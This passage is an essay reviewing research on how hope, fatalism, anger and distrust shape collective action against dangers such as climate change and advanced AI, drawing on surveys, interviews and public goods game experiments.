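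The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has made a more general case against pleasant thoughts about the future. In studies of weight loss and job hunting, she and her colleagues distinguished between expecting success, meaning judging it likely, and fantasising about it. People who expected to succeed tended to do better, while those with the rosiest fantasies tended to do worse. One explanation is that imagining success lets people enjoy it in advance, which relaxes them. Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the result they want and then the main obstacle to it. This increases effort among people who think they can overcome the obstacle, but it can lead those who doubt it to give up, so it might make matters worse for fatalists. These studies also mostly concern personal goals, whereas one person's effort cannot stop climate change.

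### Imagining a good future or a bad one

If pleasant fantasies also reduce effort against shared dangers, picturing a world that has solved climate change should make people less willing to act. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* with 413 Americans who accepted that people are at least partly responsible for climate change. One group imagined a future in which the world had dealt with the problem, chose three pictures to match it and spent at least three minutes describing it. A second group did the same for a future in which the world had failed, and a third did no such exercise. Everyone then rated their willingness to take eight kinds of action, including voting, saving energy and joining disruptive protests. A second experiment, with 440 people, added a group that wrote about the present state of the climate.

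In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) gave 382 Americans a blog post to read. The post described a bright future in 2040, a dark one, or both in turn, while a comparison group read about handwashing. The table shows average willingness to act in all three experiments, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people imagined or read about | Daysh and colleagues, first | Daysh and colleagues, second | Troy and colleagues |
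|---|---|---|---|
| A good future | 4.01 | 3.62 | 3.78 |
| A bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| Both futures | – | – | 3.68 |
| The present | – | 3.93 | – |
| Nothing, or handwashing | 3.63 | 3.35 | 3.65 |

People who pictured a good future were more willing to act than those who pictured a bad one in the first experiment and less willing in the other two, although the differences in the blog-post experiment could be chance. In all three, they were at least as willing to act as people who had imagined nothing or read about handwashing. In the second experiment, they were 0.31 points less willing than people who wrote about the present. That gap could be chance, but it could also mean that a pleasant vision motivates people less than a plain look at the problem. People who wrote about the present were about as willing to act as those who imagined a disaster.

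Daysh and colleagues think that the effects of hope and fear partly cancel out. In their second experiment, willingness to act correlated with hope at 0.18 and with fear at 0.48. Imagining a good future raised hope but lowered fear, and imagining a bad one did the reverse. If so, imagining a utopia makes people somewhat less willing to act by reducing their fear, but also encourages them to act by giving them hope. This explanation is plausible but only partly tested, because the experimenters randomly assigned which future people imagined, not which emotions they felt.

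The blog post that combined both futures did no better than the one about handwashing. It frightened people without making them more hopeful. The bright post alone raised hope only among readers who already had more faith than average in collective action, and readers argued against it more than they did against the handwashing post. People who doubt that society can act most need persuading, but they seem to be the hardest to reach with a hopeful message. All three experiments measured only intentions, which are a poor guide to effort if the unpopular tree-planting task in the 63-country experiment is typical.

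### Hope over a long campaign

Defenders of hope can reply that it matters more for keeping people going through years of setbacks than for getting them started. *From eco-anxiety to eco-hope* refers to "extensive evidence" that hope nurtures activism, but the review of hope found very few studies that follow people over time.

In *Hope and the Life Course*, Graham and Mujcic (2025) followed 25,000 Australian adults over 14 years. Those with high levels of hope went on to have better health, do better at work, and recover faster from bad events. Hope might help activists recover from defeats in the same way. But people have far more control over whether they find a job than over whether their country cuts its emissions.

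*When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) surveyed 871 people about climate change in February, May and August 2020, after Australia's severe bushfires, and compared changes in each person's despair with later changes in their willingness to act. It found little sign that despair made people less willing to join collective action. If anything, taking action seemed to lead to despair. Political despair here means something close to fatalism about institutions. A companion study, *No Matter What We Do, Nothing Is Enough* (2025), describes it as a sense of systemic injustice that nobody can change. The result counts against the idea that despair quickly ends activism, although six months is a short time, and the pandemic began between the first two surveys.

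Interviews with people who quit activism suggest that hopelessness may matter in the longer run. *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 young Californians who were active in climate groups with 17 who had left. Six of those who had left said that feeling climate breakdown would happen regardless was an obstacle to staying, compared with one of those still active. Hope was a reason to stay for eight of the active group and three of the others. The largest difference was in collective efficacy, which 94% of those still active and 53% of those who had left gave as a reason for staying. With so few people, even that gap could be due to chance, and those who had left may have remembered their time in the movement as more hopeless than it was. In both groups, more people complained of burnout than of hopelessness.

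### Working against a disaster one expects

Someone can put the chance of catastrophic warming at 90% and still campaign every weekend because they believe a strong movement could cut it to 80%. That cut is worth as much as one from 15% to 5%, and a pessimist who thinks it is achievable can have constructive hope. Students in *Efficacy and resilience are associated with environmental action* showed a similar pattern. Those with more hope were more likely to take a lead in environmental action, while optimism had no clear relation to environmental action.

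Other campaigners use the word "hope" more broadly. One active Californian told the interviewers, "I'm not hopeful that our effort will be successful", but was hopeful that people would get together and act. Castiglione and colleagues call this active hope, the writer Joanna Macy's term for hope that people practise whether or not they expect to succeed. Hoping that others will join in is ordinary hope, but acting because it is right, whatever the result, doesn't require hope. Nine of the 18 active participants and nine of the 17 who had left gave this sense of duty as a reason for taking part. If they describe themselves correctly, HINDER's second premise, that people act only if they believe action works, is too strong. But duty was about as common a reason among those who left, so it doesn't explain who stayed.

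Climate scientists also report hope alongside a sense that disaster is inevitable. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* describes a project in which scientists wrote about their feelings, some of them twice. Researchers separated "logic based" hope, which came from specific improvements the scientists had noticed, from "wishful" hope, a desire for change without a belief that it was possible, which on the standard account is only a wish. Those writing for the second time expressed hope or optimism more often (71, up from 48), even though logic-based hope had declined. Counting how often people say they are hopeful could therefore mislead readers about how much those people think anyone can do.

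The climate activist Wen Stephenson, who writes openly about his own despair, told the news outlet Drilled that despair is rational "on some level" but politically defeating. He said people need to work through it, preferably with others. The Californian interviews fit this advice. Those still active often turned to their group when they felt hopeless, while those who had left tended to cope alone, one by gardening or sitting by a river. Another of those who had left had kept campaigning for more than a year after losing hope.

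## Anger and blame

Of the four people who put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, Ines seemed the most likely to protest, because she blames the companies that build the technology. Research on anger mostly supports that guess. But anger does much less to encourage some other useful responses, and people can be very angry about small dangers.

Most theories of emotion hold that a feeling begins with a judgement about one's situation. In *From individual to collective climate emotions and actions*, Brosch (2025) writes that anger begins with the judgement that someone has behaved unfairly and could have acted differently, and that it makes people want to confront the offender and put things right. Fear does not require an offender, so people are more likely to fear an earthquake than to be angry with it. In *Climate emotions*, the psychologist Thea Gregersen describes sadness as a response to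 a loss that nobody can undo.

Climate change is hard to be angry at anyone in particular about, since almost everyone who suffers from it has also contributed to it. People can more easily direct their anger at a technology that a few companies build, such as advanced AI.

### From anger to collective action

Protest costs each participant time and effort, while the benefits also go to those who stay at home. A purely self-interested person would rarely join. The social identity model of collective action, which van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, developed, explains why people join anyway:

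1. A person identifies with a group, such as students or the residents of a town.
2. When someone treats the group unfairly, the person takes it as an injury to themselves and becomes angry, even if they have lost nothing personally.
3. Belonging to the group also makes the person more confident that its members can achieve something together.
4. Anger and this collective efficacy each make the person more willing to act.
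5. Identifying with the group also makes people more willing to act directly, apart from its effects on anger and efficacy.

Later versions add moral conviction, which strengthens all of these motives. In the statistical form of the model, the effects of anger and efficacy are added together, so a very angry person may act despite doubting that the group will win. That conflicts with HINDER's second premise, that people act against a danger only if they believe action works.

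The 2008 paper pooled 182 results and found medium-sized effects of identity, injustice and efficacy. In 2021 Maximilian Agostini and Martijn van Zomeren published a meta-analysis of 1,235 results from 403 samples, with 123,707 people in total. They separated what people did, such as signing a petition, from what they intended to do or supported.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions or support | Correlation with behaviour |
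|---|---|---|
| Identifying with the group | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Anger or a sense of injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Belief that the group can succeed | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Anger or a sense of injustice accounts for about 15% of the variation in what people intend to do and 6% of the variation in what they do. The link with moral conviction appears to weaken less between intention and behaviour, but only ten results measure its link to behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, but nine of the results on injustice could separate cause from effect. Their average effect was 0.29, so a sense of injustice probably causes some action.

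### What people are angry about

Gregersen, Gisle Andersen and Endre Tvinnereim surveyed 2,046 Norwegians for *The strength and content of climate anger* (2023). They asked how strongly people felt various emotions about climate change, then asked in an open question what made them angry. Anger predicted activism better than any other emotion did. According to The Swaddle's *Anger About Climate Change Is Actually Productive, Says Research*, it predicted activism seven times as strongly as hope did. That ratio could reflect how weakly hope predicts activism as much as how strongly anger does. A general question about hope combines constructive hope with denial hope, which have opposite effects.

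Of the four kinds of response, anger was linked mainly to political participation. Angry people supported climate policies somewhat more, but fear and guilt predicted that support better. Anger was unrelated to people's efforts to cut their own emissions, which were more closely linked to sadness and fear.

The most common reason for anger was that human actions cause climate change. Many people blamed someone in particular, usually politicians, while others were angry about human qualities in general. About 10% of answers expressed what the researchers call contrarian anger, which came from people who doubted the threat or disliked the measures against it. These people did less of every action the survey measured.

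One result casts some doubt on the idea that blaming a specific culprit drives protest. Among angry people, those who named someone responsible were no more active than the rest, and no more supportive of climate policy. Those who were angry about human actions or qualities showed more activism, policy support and personal effort. Lubag (2024), in *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?*, quotes a further finding that anger at climate denial or at people who put money first was linked only to activism. The categories may be too crude to settle this, because someone who wrote "greed" could well have had oil companies in mind. Still, a low opinion of humanity evidently doesn't stop angry people from campaigning.

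Australians who are angry about climate change are most often angry at other people's inaction and apathy. Stanley, Leviston and colleagues (2025), in *The various forms of anger about climate change in Australia*, surveyed 5,244 people, of whom 48.6% were at least somewhat angry about climate change, and identified 13 kinds of anger. Anger at deniers and at big polluters was less common.

Surveys disagree about whether anger changes private behaviour. Mad in America's *Moving From Eco-Anxiety to Eco-Anger Can Help Us Confront Climate Change* reports an earlier Australian study in which angrier people did more about climate change, both in their own lives and collectively. *Emotional reactions to climate change* surveyed representative samples from France, Germany, Norway and Britain and found that outrage was associated with plans to save energy, while hope and guilt were associated with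 support for higher taxes and prices.

### Guilt, worry and other people's anger

Experiments also suggest that guilt wins more support for policy than anger does. In one that Brosch describes, Americans read a fictional text about climate change that made them feel either guilty or angry. Only guilt raised their support for climate policies. In a German experiment, information about environmental damage made people feel guilt, shame, sadness and anger, but only guilt and shame predicted whether they signed a petition. In another German study, people who felt guilty wanted to repair the damage, while people who felt angry wanted to punish whoever had caused it, which may explain the difference.

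Among people who protest, the importance of anger depends on the kind of protest. In a survey of 203 British members of Extinction Rebellion, a movement that blocks roads and breaks laws, anger was the only emotion that still predicted past and planned activism once the researchers accounted for other motives. Participation in the Fridays for Future school strikes was linked to a wider mix of emotions. Anger about climate policy predicted participation among 500 young Germans, while worry predicted it among 4,057 Swiss people. Among 638 Swiss students, the best predictor was how much they enjoyed protesting.

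Anger can also affect people who only hear about it. In an American experiment described on an LSE blog, some participants saw a line graph of rising anger among Americans about climate inaction, while others saw trends in television viewing. Brosch reports that the news of growing anger made people expect more collective action, see more public support for climate policy and support action more themselves. In a second experiment, telling participants that most Americans were angry about environmental issues raised their support for policies, while saying that most were hopeful about solutions had no effect or backfired. A conditional cooperator like Piet has good reason to respond this way, because angry neighbours look more likely to do their part than hopeful ones, who may be waiting for someone else to act.

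### Anger and the size of a danger

Anger is useful against catastrophic risk only if people are angry about the right things. In the 1980s the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman argued that the public's idea of risk has two parts, hazard and outrage. Hazard is the harm experts estimate, such as expected deaths per year. Outrage covers whatever else upsets people about a danger, such as dread, unfamiliarity, unfairness, lack of choice and distrust of those in charge, so it is broader than anger at someone to blame. Sandman thought hazard and outrage were only weakly correlated, so people are often angry about small hazards and calm about large ones.

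The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had found something similar by asking people to rate dangers. They used "dread" for a cluster of features that tend to go together: a danger is hard to control, could kill many people at once and distributes its harms unfairly. The more a danger has these features, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. That supports HELP, though the demand for regulation depends on more than how many people a technology is likely to kill.

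Nuclear power is the standard example. In the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths in an ordinary year, but they expected enormous losses in a disaster. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, yet Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal.

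The example is less damning than it looks, because annual deaths are a poor measure of a danger whose worst case has not happened. By that measure, nuclear war would have seemed harmless in 1960. People who worry about the worst case may be asking a better question than experts who count average deaths, even if they overestimate how bad a reactor accident would be. For catastrophic technology, underestimating the danger is probably the more serious mistake. A company that is polite, open and fair to its neighbours might provoke little outrage even if the technology it is building could kill them.

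People can also direct their anger at the remedies. Gregersen notes that anger motivates campaigns against wind farms and carbon taxes as well as campaigns for climate action, and France's Yellow Vests protested over climate policies. *The strength and content of climate anger* classifies this as contrarian anger, but the psychology is much the same. *Testing the anger and the being-moved path to anti-wind farm protest* uses an extended version of the social identity model to study opponents of wind farms. Someone who thinks a turbine has been forced on their village sees an injustice and someone to blame for it, whatever the turbine does for the climate.

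Some people direct their anger at bystanders. In an experiment described by The Society Pages, University of Leeds researchers showed British participants either a dry scientific video about climate change or a threatening one. The results suggest that the threat led people with authoritarian leanings to turn their anger on groups that don't conform instead of the politicians who had failed to act. Angry language may also deepen political divisions. Brosch cites research showing that moral and emotional wording helps messages spread among people who agree politically, but makes them less likely to reach the other side. A treaty or a carbon tax needs support from both sides to survive changes of government.

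### When lawful protest seems useless

Someone who is angry but thinks that petitions and marches achieve nothing might give up, or might turn to more extreme methods. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, tested the second possibility in three surveys. In the first, 332 German students said how likely they were to take part in actions against tuition fees, from signing a legal complaint to setting fire to university buildings. All of these actions had already occurred.

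Students who were angrier, or who had more faith in what students could achieve together, were more willing to protest lawfully. On seven-point scales, each extra point of anger went with 0.38 points more willingness, and each extra point of faith with 0.36. Anger also went with willingness to block buildings and roads, though less strongly (0.23). It was unrelated to willingness to use violence. Students who had little faith in their group, or who felt contempt for supporters of the fees, were very slightly more willing to use violence. But almost no students were willing to use violence at all, so the survey provides very little evidence about those who were.

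The other surveys, of 156 Muslims in India and 466 in Britain, asked about support for violence by others. Across all three surveys, participants with a lower sense of efficacy tended to be more accepting of extreme action. Tausch and colleagues suggest that people who feel powerless may think they have nothing to lose, but add that violence can also be a calculated attempt to win attention or provoke the authorities. Sympathizing with violence is also very different from taking part in it. One statement the Indian participants rated was that they understood some groups' reasons for violence even though they did not condone it.

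Later evidence is less favourable to the idea. In Agostini and van Zomeren's meta-analysis, people with more faith in their group were more likely to support or join collective action, even when the measure included violence. The correlation was 0.31 across 21 results, not reliably different from the 0.37 for peaceful action. Some of these measures mix violent and peaceful acts, which could hide a negative link with violence alone. Uysal, Saavedra and Drury (2024), in *Beyond normative and non‐normative*, reviewed 37 studies of radical and violent action and question whether a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable protest is useful. The German students' willingness to block roads followed much the same pattern as their willingness to march, which gives some support to that doubt.

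Part of the disagreement may come from the word "efficacy", which can refer to lawful protest or to action of any kind. A student who thinks that petitions are useless but that arson would frighten the government has little faith in lawful protest, but is not a fatalist, because a fatalist would expect arson to fail too.

### Outraged and fatalistic at once

A person can be both angry and fatalistic. Anger requires a judgement that somebody could have acted differently in the past, while fatalism is a belief about what people can still change. Ines might decide that the companies could easily have stopped ten years ago but that nobody can stop them now. She would then have every reason to be furious, even though she expected nothing from a march. The four-country survey fits this account, because outrage was associated with moral concern and the belief that humans cause climate change, while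 hope was associated with belief in remedies. *Emotional responses to climate change in Norway and Ireland* (Marczak, Wierzba and colleagues, 2024) also measures climate anger, contempt and powerlessness as separate responses. The political despair of Australians surveyed after the bushfires, a sense of injustice that nobody can change, comes close to combining outrage with fatalism.

Someone who is outraged at the companies but thinks disaster is inevitable could still want them punished, because the purpose of punishment can be retribution. That person might therefore vote for fines or prosecutions, which could deter other companies, while seeing no point in safety rules or a treaty.

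Outrage may turn into contempt over time. Tausch and colleagues cite research showing that contempt often grows out of earlier anger that changed nothing, especially towards people one has no control over. Angry people usually want the offender to change, but contemptuous people have stopped expecting it, which makes compromise harder. In the German survey, contempt, unlike anger, was associated with willingness to be violent. No study cited here follows the same people from anger through powerlessness to violence. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) reports two German surveys in which hopelessness about the environment was unrelated to environmentally friendly behaviour but was associated with lower life satisfaction.

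Campaigners who stir up anger have good reason to offer a solution too. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reexamines the American experiment with 17 interventions and finds that climate advocacy rose most when an intervention aroused both negative emotions, such as anger and guilt, and positive ones, such as hope and pride. In a follow-up with 1,986 people, combining emotional content with the message that action works increased advocacy more than either did alone.

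## Distrust of other people

Some people would give up money to make a catastrophe less likely, but only if they expected others to do the same. Economists have studied such people using games played for real money. The games also separate pessimism about a danger from pessimism about other people, which are easy to confuse.

### Conditional cooperation

In a public goods game, each member of a group gets some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had 44 students in Zurich play in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens, so it was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. Someone who kept everything while the other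 three gave everything ended up with 44.

The students also filled in a table with the amount they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. Most such experiments record only what people give, not what they would have given if they had expected something different of the others. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined their contribution after the others had made theirs, so the answers could cost the students money. They played only once, so nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity.

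Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, but gave less and less as the others went above that. Three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did.

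When people play a public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually decline, and these tables suggest why. In a group of three conditional cooperators and one free rider, who gives nothing, each cooperator might start by giving 12 tokens and then match the average that the other three members gave in the previous round. That average is 8 after the first round, so the cooperators give 8 tokens each in the second, then 5.3, then 3.6. The free rider causes their contributions to fall by a third each round, even though they are willing to match the others in full. If the cooperators had expected less at the start and given only 6 tokens each, they would have given half as much in every round.

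Fischbacher and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and their sample of 44 students is small. Unlike citizens, the players also could not punish free riders or vote for a rule that bound everyone.

### How much trust a danger requires

A public goods game rewards every contribution a little, but many efforts to prevent a disaster either succeed or fail. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that works this way. Six students had €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The group's target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If they reached the target by the end, everyone kept their remaining money; otherwise, they all risked losing it.

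Of the ten groups that played with a 90% risk of loss, five reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none of ten at 10%. With so few groups, the difference between the 90% and 50% results could be chance, but the difference between the 90% and 10% results probably isn't.

A simplified version shows how much trust a player needs. Suppose everyone pays once, and the group reaches the target only if this player and all five others pay their €20. Let r be the risk of loss if the group falls short, and t the chance that the others pay. A player who pays keeps €20, unless the others fail to pay and the loss then happens, so the average result is 20 × (1 − r(1 − t)). A player who doesn't pay keeps €40 if the loss doesn't happen, which averages 40 × (1 − r). Paying is better when

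t > (1 − r) / r.

| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Average result of not paying | Chance that the others pay must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 11% (1/9) |
| 80% | €8 | 25% |
| 70% | €12 | 43% |
| 60% | €16 | 67% |
| 50% | €20 | Paying is never strictly better |
| 10% | €36 | Paying is always worse |

Pessimism about the danger therefore gives people more reason to pay, while pessimism about other people gives them less. If the risk is 50%, even a player who is certain the others will pay gets €20 on average either way, although a cautious person might prefer a sure €20 to an even chance of €40. Someone who thinks the risk is 60% should pay only if the others are more likely than not to do so, while at 90% a one-in-eight chance is enough. This supports the first premise of HELP, that people act only on dangers they take seriously.

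The table shows that distrust did not harm the groups that failed at 10%, because players who kept all their money could expect €36, compared with the €20 they would have had after paying. Failure clearly left people worse off only at 90%. The simplified version of the experiment can't explain why half the groups failed at 90%, because it leaves out the temptation to pay less and hope that someone else makes up the difference.

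Fatalism, or doubt that the remedy works, increases the trust in other people that a player needs to justify paying, whereas pessimism about the danger of inaction reduces it. The game assumes that reaching the target removes the danger completely. If a risk s remains, the chance that the others pay must exceed (1 − r) / (r − s) for paying to be the better choice. With r at 90%, the player needs to be more than 25% confident in the others when s is 50%, compared with 11% when s is zero. With s at 80%, paying is not strictly better even if the others are certain to pay.

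### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in that game knew exactly how much money would keep them safe. People facing real dangers rarely do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this matters by having 400 German students play in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents and another ten at €1. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. Before buying, the students told one another how many chips they intended to buy, but they were free to change their minds.

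When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten did so in a version where the loss could be from €10 to €20. But when players knew only that the required number was between 100 and 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss.

The reason is that one more chip can be worth much less to its buyer when the required number is uncertain. If the group needs 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the required number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also pays 5 cents, so the buyer gets back only 20 cents of the €1 spent, although the chip is worth €2 to the ten members together.

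A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the width of the range. By the same arithmetic, buying the chips that make the group safe leaves each member better off only if the range is no wider than about 16 chips. The results changed close to that point. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups made sure of avoiding disaster and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it. When players knew the number of chips needed, 98% bought at least as many as they had promised. That share fell to 80%, 55%, 46% and 18% as the range widened.

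These players came from the same student population, so differences in character probably don't explain why only some kept their word. In questionnaires, players who knew the required number were more trusting, because they could see that the others had a strong reason to keep their word. Players who distrusted each other in the other games were mostly reading the incentives correctly. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries can't rely on fear of a climate threshold and need treaties that change the incentives, such as the Montreal Protocol with its trade restrictions.

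*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a game experiment in which groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. This communication helped cooperative players cope when the group fell behind, but it did not affect free riders.

### What people think others would do

If many people are conditional cooperators, underestimating their neighbours' willingness to help could stop them from acting. In the largest survey on this, conducted in 2021 and 2022, the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. They also asked how many others in their country would. According to Our World in Data, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in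 every country. In *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’* (Evans, 2024), the economists say that a majority was willing to give in 114 of the countries, but that in 110 countries most people thought the willing were a minority.

People involved in international negotiations make the same mistake. e-mc2.gr's *Underestimating support for climate action limits political decision making, study says* reports that participants in the UN Environment Assembly guessed 37%. This matters for HELP's third premise because governments can't respond to a demand they don't know about.

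But people can say yes in a survey without giving any money. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes research by Kevin Tiede and colleagues that gave people a chance to donate. In one of their surveys, 37% said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and 4% actually did. Participants guessed that 34% would say yes, which was slightly too pessimistic, and that 23% would donate, which was far too optimistic.

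Tiede and colleagues think that much of this error has little to do with trust. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* explains that people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess closer to the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. This tendency could also explain why Canadians greatly overestimated how many other Canadians were climate doomers. It can't fully explain the global survey, where people guessed 43% when the true figure was 69%. Guessing closer to the middle would have produced something like 60%, so some of that error looks like real pessimism about other people.

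People also seem to underestimate what others do. In *Society might be greener than you think*, participants underestimated how much others gave to offset carbon emissions and how often they avoided meat or used public transport. The greenest participants overestimated how much others did and the least green underestimated it, which suggests that people partly judge others by themselves. Defenders of the surveys told Drilled that people's stated willingness to pay correlates with their real donations. That can be true even if very few people donate, as long as most donors had said they would.

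### Telling people the truth about each other

The simplest way to test whether the error holds people back is to correct it. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of their compatriots who believe that humans are at least partly causing climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants the true figure.

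Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, the news made almost no difference. They may have become slightly more willing to voice their opinion to strangers (d = 0.05, with a margin of error that includes zero). They did not become more willing to change how they lived, more supportive of government action or more confident that their country could achieve anything together. A smaller follow-up in Brazil suggests that people took in the information, since those who saw the true figure raised their estimates by about 11 points.

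In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues found a similar result in Germany. They showed half their participants real poll results, including majorities of 73% for a tax on aviation fuel and 78% for closing coal-fired power stations by 2038. Two weeks later, these participants still gave higher estimates of public support, but their own attitudes and plans had hardly changed.

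After an earlier failure of this kind, Falk suggested in Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024) that telling people what others are willing to do may work better than telling them what others think. This fits the theory, because a conditional cooperator needs to know whether others will contribute, and an opinion is weak evidence of that. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, correcting Americans' beliefs about how many others behave in climate-friendly ways, or think people should, made them more willing to act and more supportive of climate policies.

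Tiede and colleagues tested Falk's suggestion and found only part of the effect he predicted. People who learned that 68% were willing to give 1% of their income said they were more willing to give, but they did not donate more. So few people donated at all that the experiment could have missed a small benefit, and 1% of a household's income is a lot to ask for in a survey.

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think may do more for public action than for private giving. In the experiment in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, participants learned how many people support carbon taxes. Those who had guessed too low did not donate more to a group that campaigns for climate policies, and those who had guessed too high donated less. But participants accepted a smaller payment to attend a discussion of climate policy with their peers. Learning that others agree makes speaking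 up less awkward, but it doesn't change what a donation costs.

Bad news about other people may also influence behavior more than good news does. Barnfield and colleagues cite a 2014 American experiment in which people became less willing to act after being told, falsely, that only a small minority would. Often, telling people that a majority would act had no effect. If this difference is real, public talk about other people's apathy could do harm that a later correction doesn't undo.

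### Trust and protest

Protest is also a public good that depends on what people expect of each other. A march of fifty thousand people is safer for everyone in it and more likely to succeed than a march of fifty, which is easy to ignore or for the police to break up. Benson and Rochon (2004), in *Interpersonal Trust and the Magnitude of Protest*, reasoned that people who trust others should expect a larger turnout and so be more willing to join. They tested this with survey answers from 34,129 people in 33 countries in 1990.

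People who said that most people can be trusted were more likely to have taken part in each form of protest the survey covered, after allowing for age, sex, education, political values and how free their country was. Their odds of having only signed a petition, rather than done nothing, were 35% higher. Their odds of having also joined a boycott and a lawful demonstration were 80% higher, and their odds of having gone as far as occupying a building were almost double. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% higher odds would turn a 10% chance into about 17%.

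The relationship is weaker in some comparisons. Among people who had already joined a boycott, those with more trust were not reliably more likely to have gone on to join demonstrations, strikes or occupations. Benson and Rochon suggest that people planning something illegal rely on comrades they know, so their trust in strangers matters less. Countries with more trust had more protest by the survey's measure (r = 0.55), but the correlation with a count of protests in news reports was only 0.13, which could easily be chance. The survey asked whether people had ever protested, so some may have become more trusting after a good experience of marching with strangers.

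Trusting strangers and trusting one's own circle seem to encourage different kinds of political participation. In *Forms of Interpersonal Trust and Types of Political Participation*, Crepaz and Polk used surveys from 11 rich democracies to compare trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances with trust in people of other religions or nationalities and people one has just met. People who trusted their own circle more were more likely to vote, while those who trusted outsiders more were more likely to sign petitions, boycott products and demonstrate. Earlier studies disagreed about whether social trust increases participation, and Crepaz and Polk think this may be because those studies mixed the two kinds of trust.

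Ines's distrust of the companies gives her a reason to protest, but these findings imply that she is more likely to go if she trusts the strangers who might march beside her. Someone who distrusts both may be just as angry but stay at home. HELP's case for distrust is therefore strongest when people distrust the developers of a technology but not each other.

### Mistaken and accurate distrust

Whether Piet is wrong about his neighbours depends on what he expects of them. If he thinks they won't donate 1% of their income, he is right about 96% of the people in Tiede's survey. Benson and Rochon cite a similar estimate for activism, that fewer than 5% of a cause's supporters typically become active. But if he thinks his neighbours don't want anything done, he is probably wrong, since 89% of people in the global survey wanted their government to do more. (That figure doesn't guarantee support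 for any particular tax, as Andre and colleagues acknowledge.)

People who call for government action but don't donate may, like Piet, be unwilling to pay alone but willing to vote for a rule that binds everyone, which isn't hypocritical. HINDER's third premise, that distrust lowers cooperation, therefore applies more strongly to voluntary sacrifice than to support for compulsory rules. Whether distrustful people obey those rules, for instance in a pandemic, is a separate question.

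Sometimes distrust is accurate only because everyone shares it. In the simplified game with a 90% risk, if all six players expect the others to keep their money, they will keep their own and all be right. Each will then end up with an average of €4. If all six had expected the others to pay, they would have paid too, been equally right, and each kept €20. Distrust may therefore be justified by how people behave now but still be a poor guide to how they would behave if they expected more of each other.

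Reassurance alone is a risky way to get people to cooperate. If a campaign exaggerates how much others are doing, people who contribute only when others do will cut back once they find others doing less than they expected, as they do in repeated public goods games. A rule or penalty that gives everyone a reason to contribute is more reliable, because people can then expect others to cooperate without thinking well of them. Citizens can ask a government to impose such a rule, but rival states have no government above them and must agree on their own checks and penalties.

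## Distrust of government and taking part in politics

A binding rule spares people from having to trust their neighbours, but somebody has to get the government to pass it. People who think officials are incompetent or dishonest have more reason to pressure them but less reason to expect that to work.

### Gamson's hypothesis

In 1968 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that people mobilise most when they distrust the government and believe they can influence it, a belief known as efficacy. Distrust gives them a motive, since people who trust officials can leave the work to them, and efficacy gives them reason to think their effort won't be wasted. Later researchers named the four combinations of high or low trust with high or low efficacy.

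| | Believes they can influence the government | Doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the government** | "Assured": votes and campaigns by the usual methods | "Subordinate": obeys the law and leaves decisions to officials |
| **Distrusts the government** | "Dissident": most likely to protest | "Alienated": withdraws from politics |

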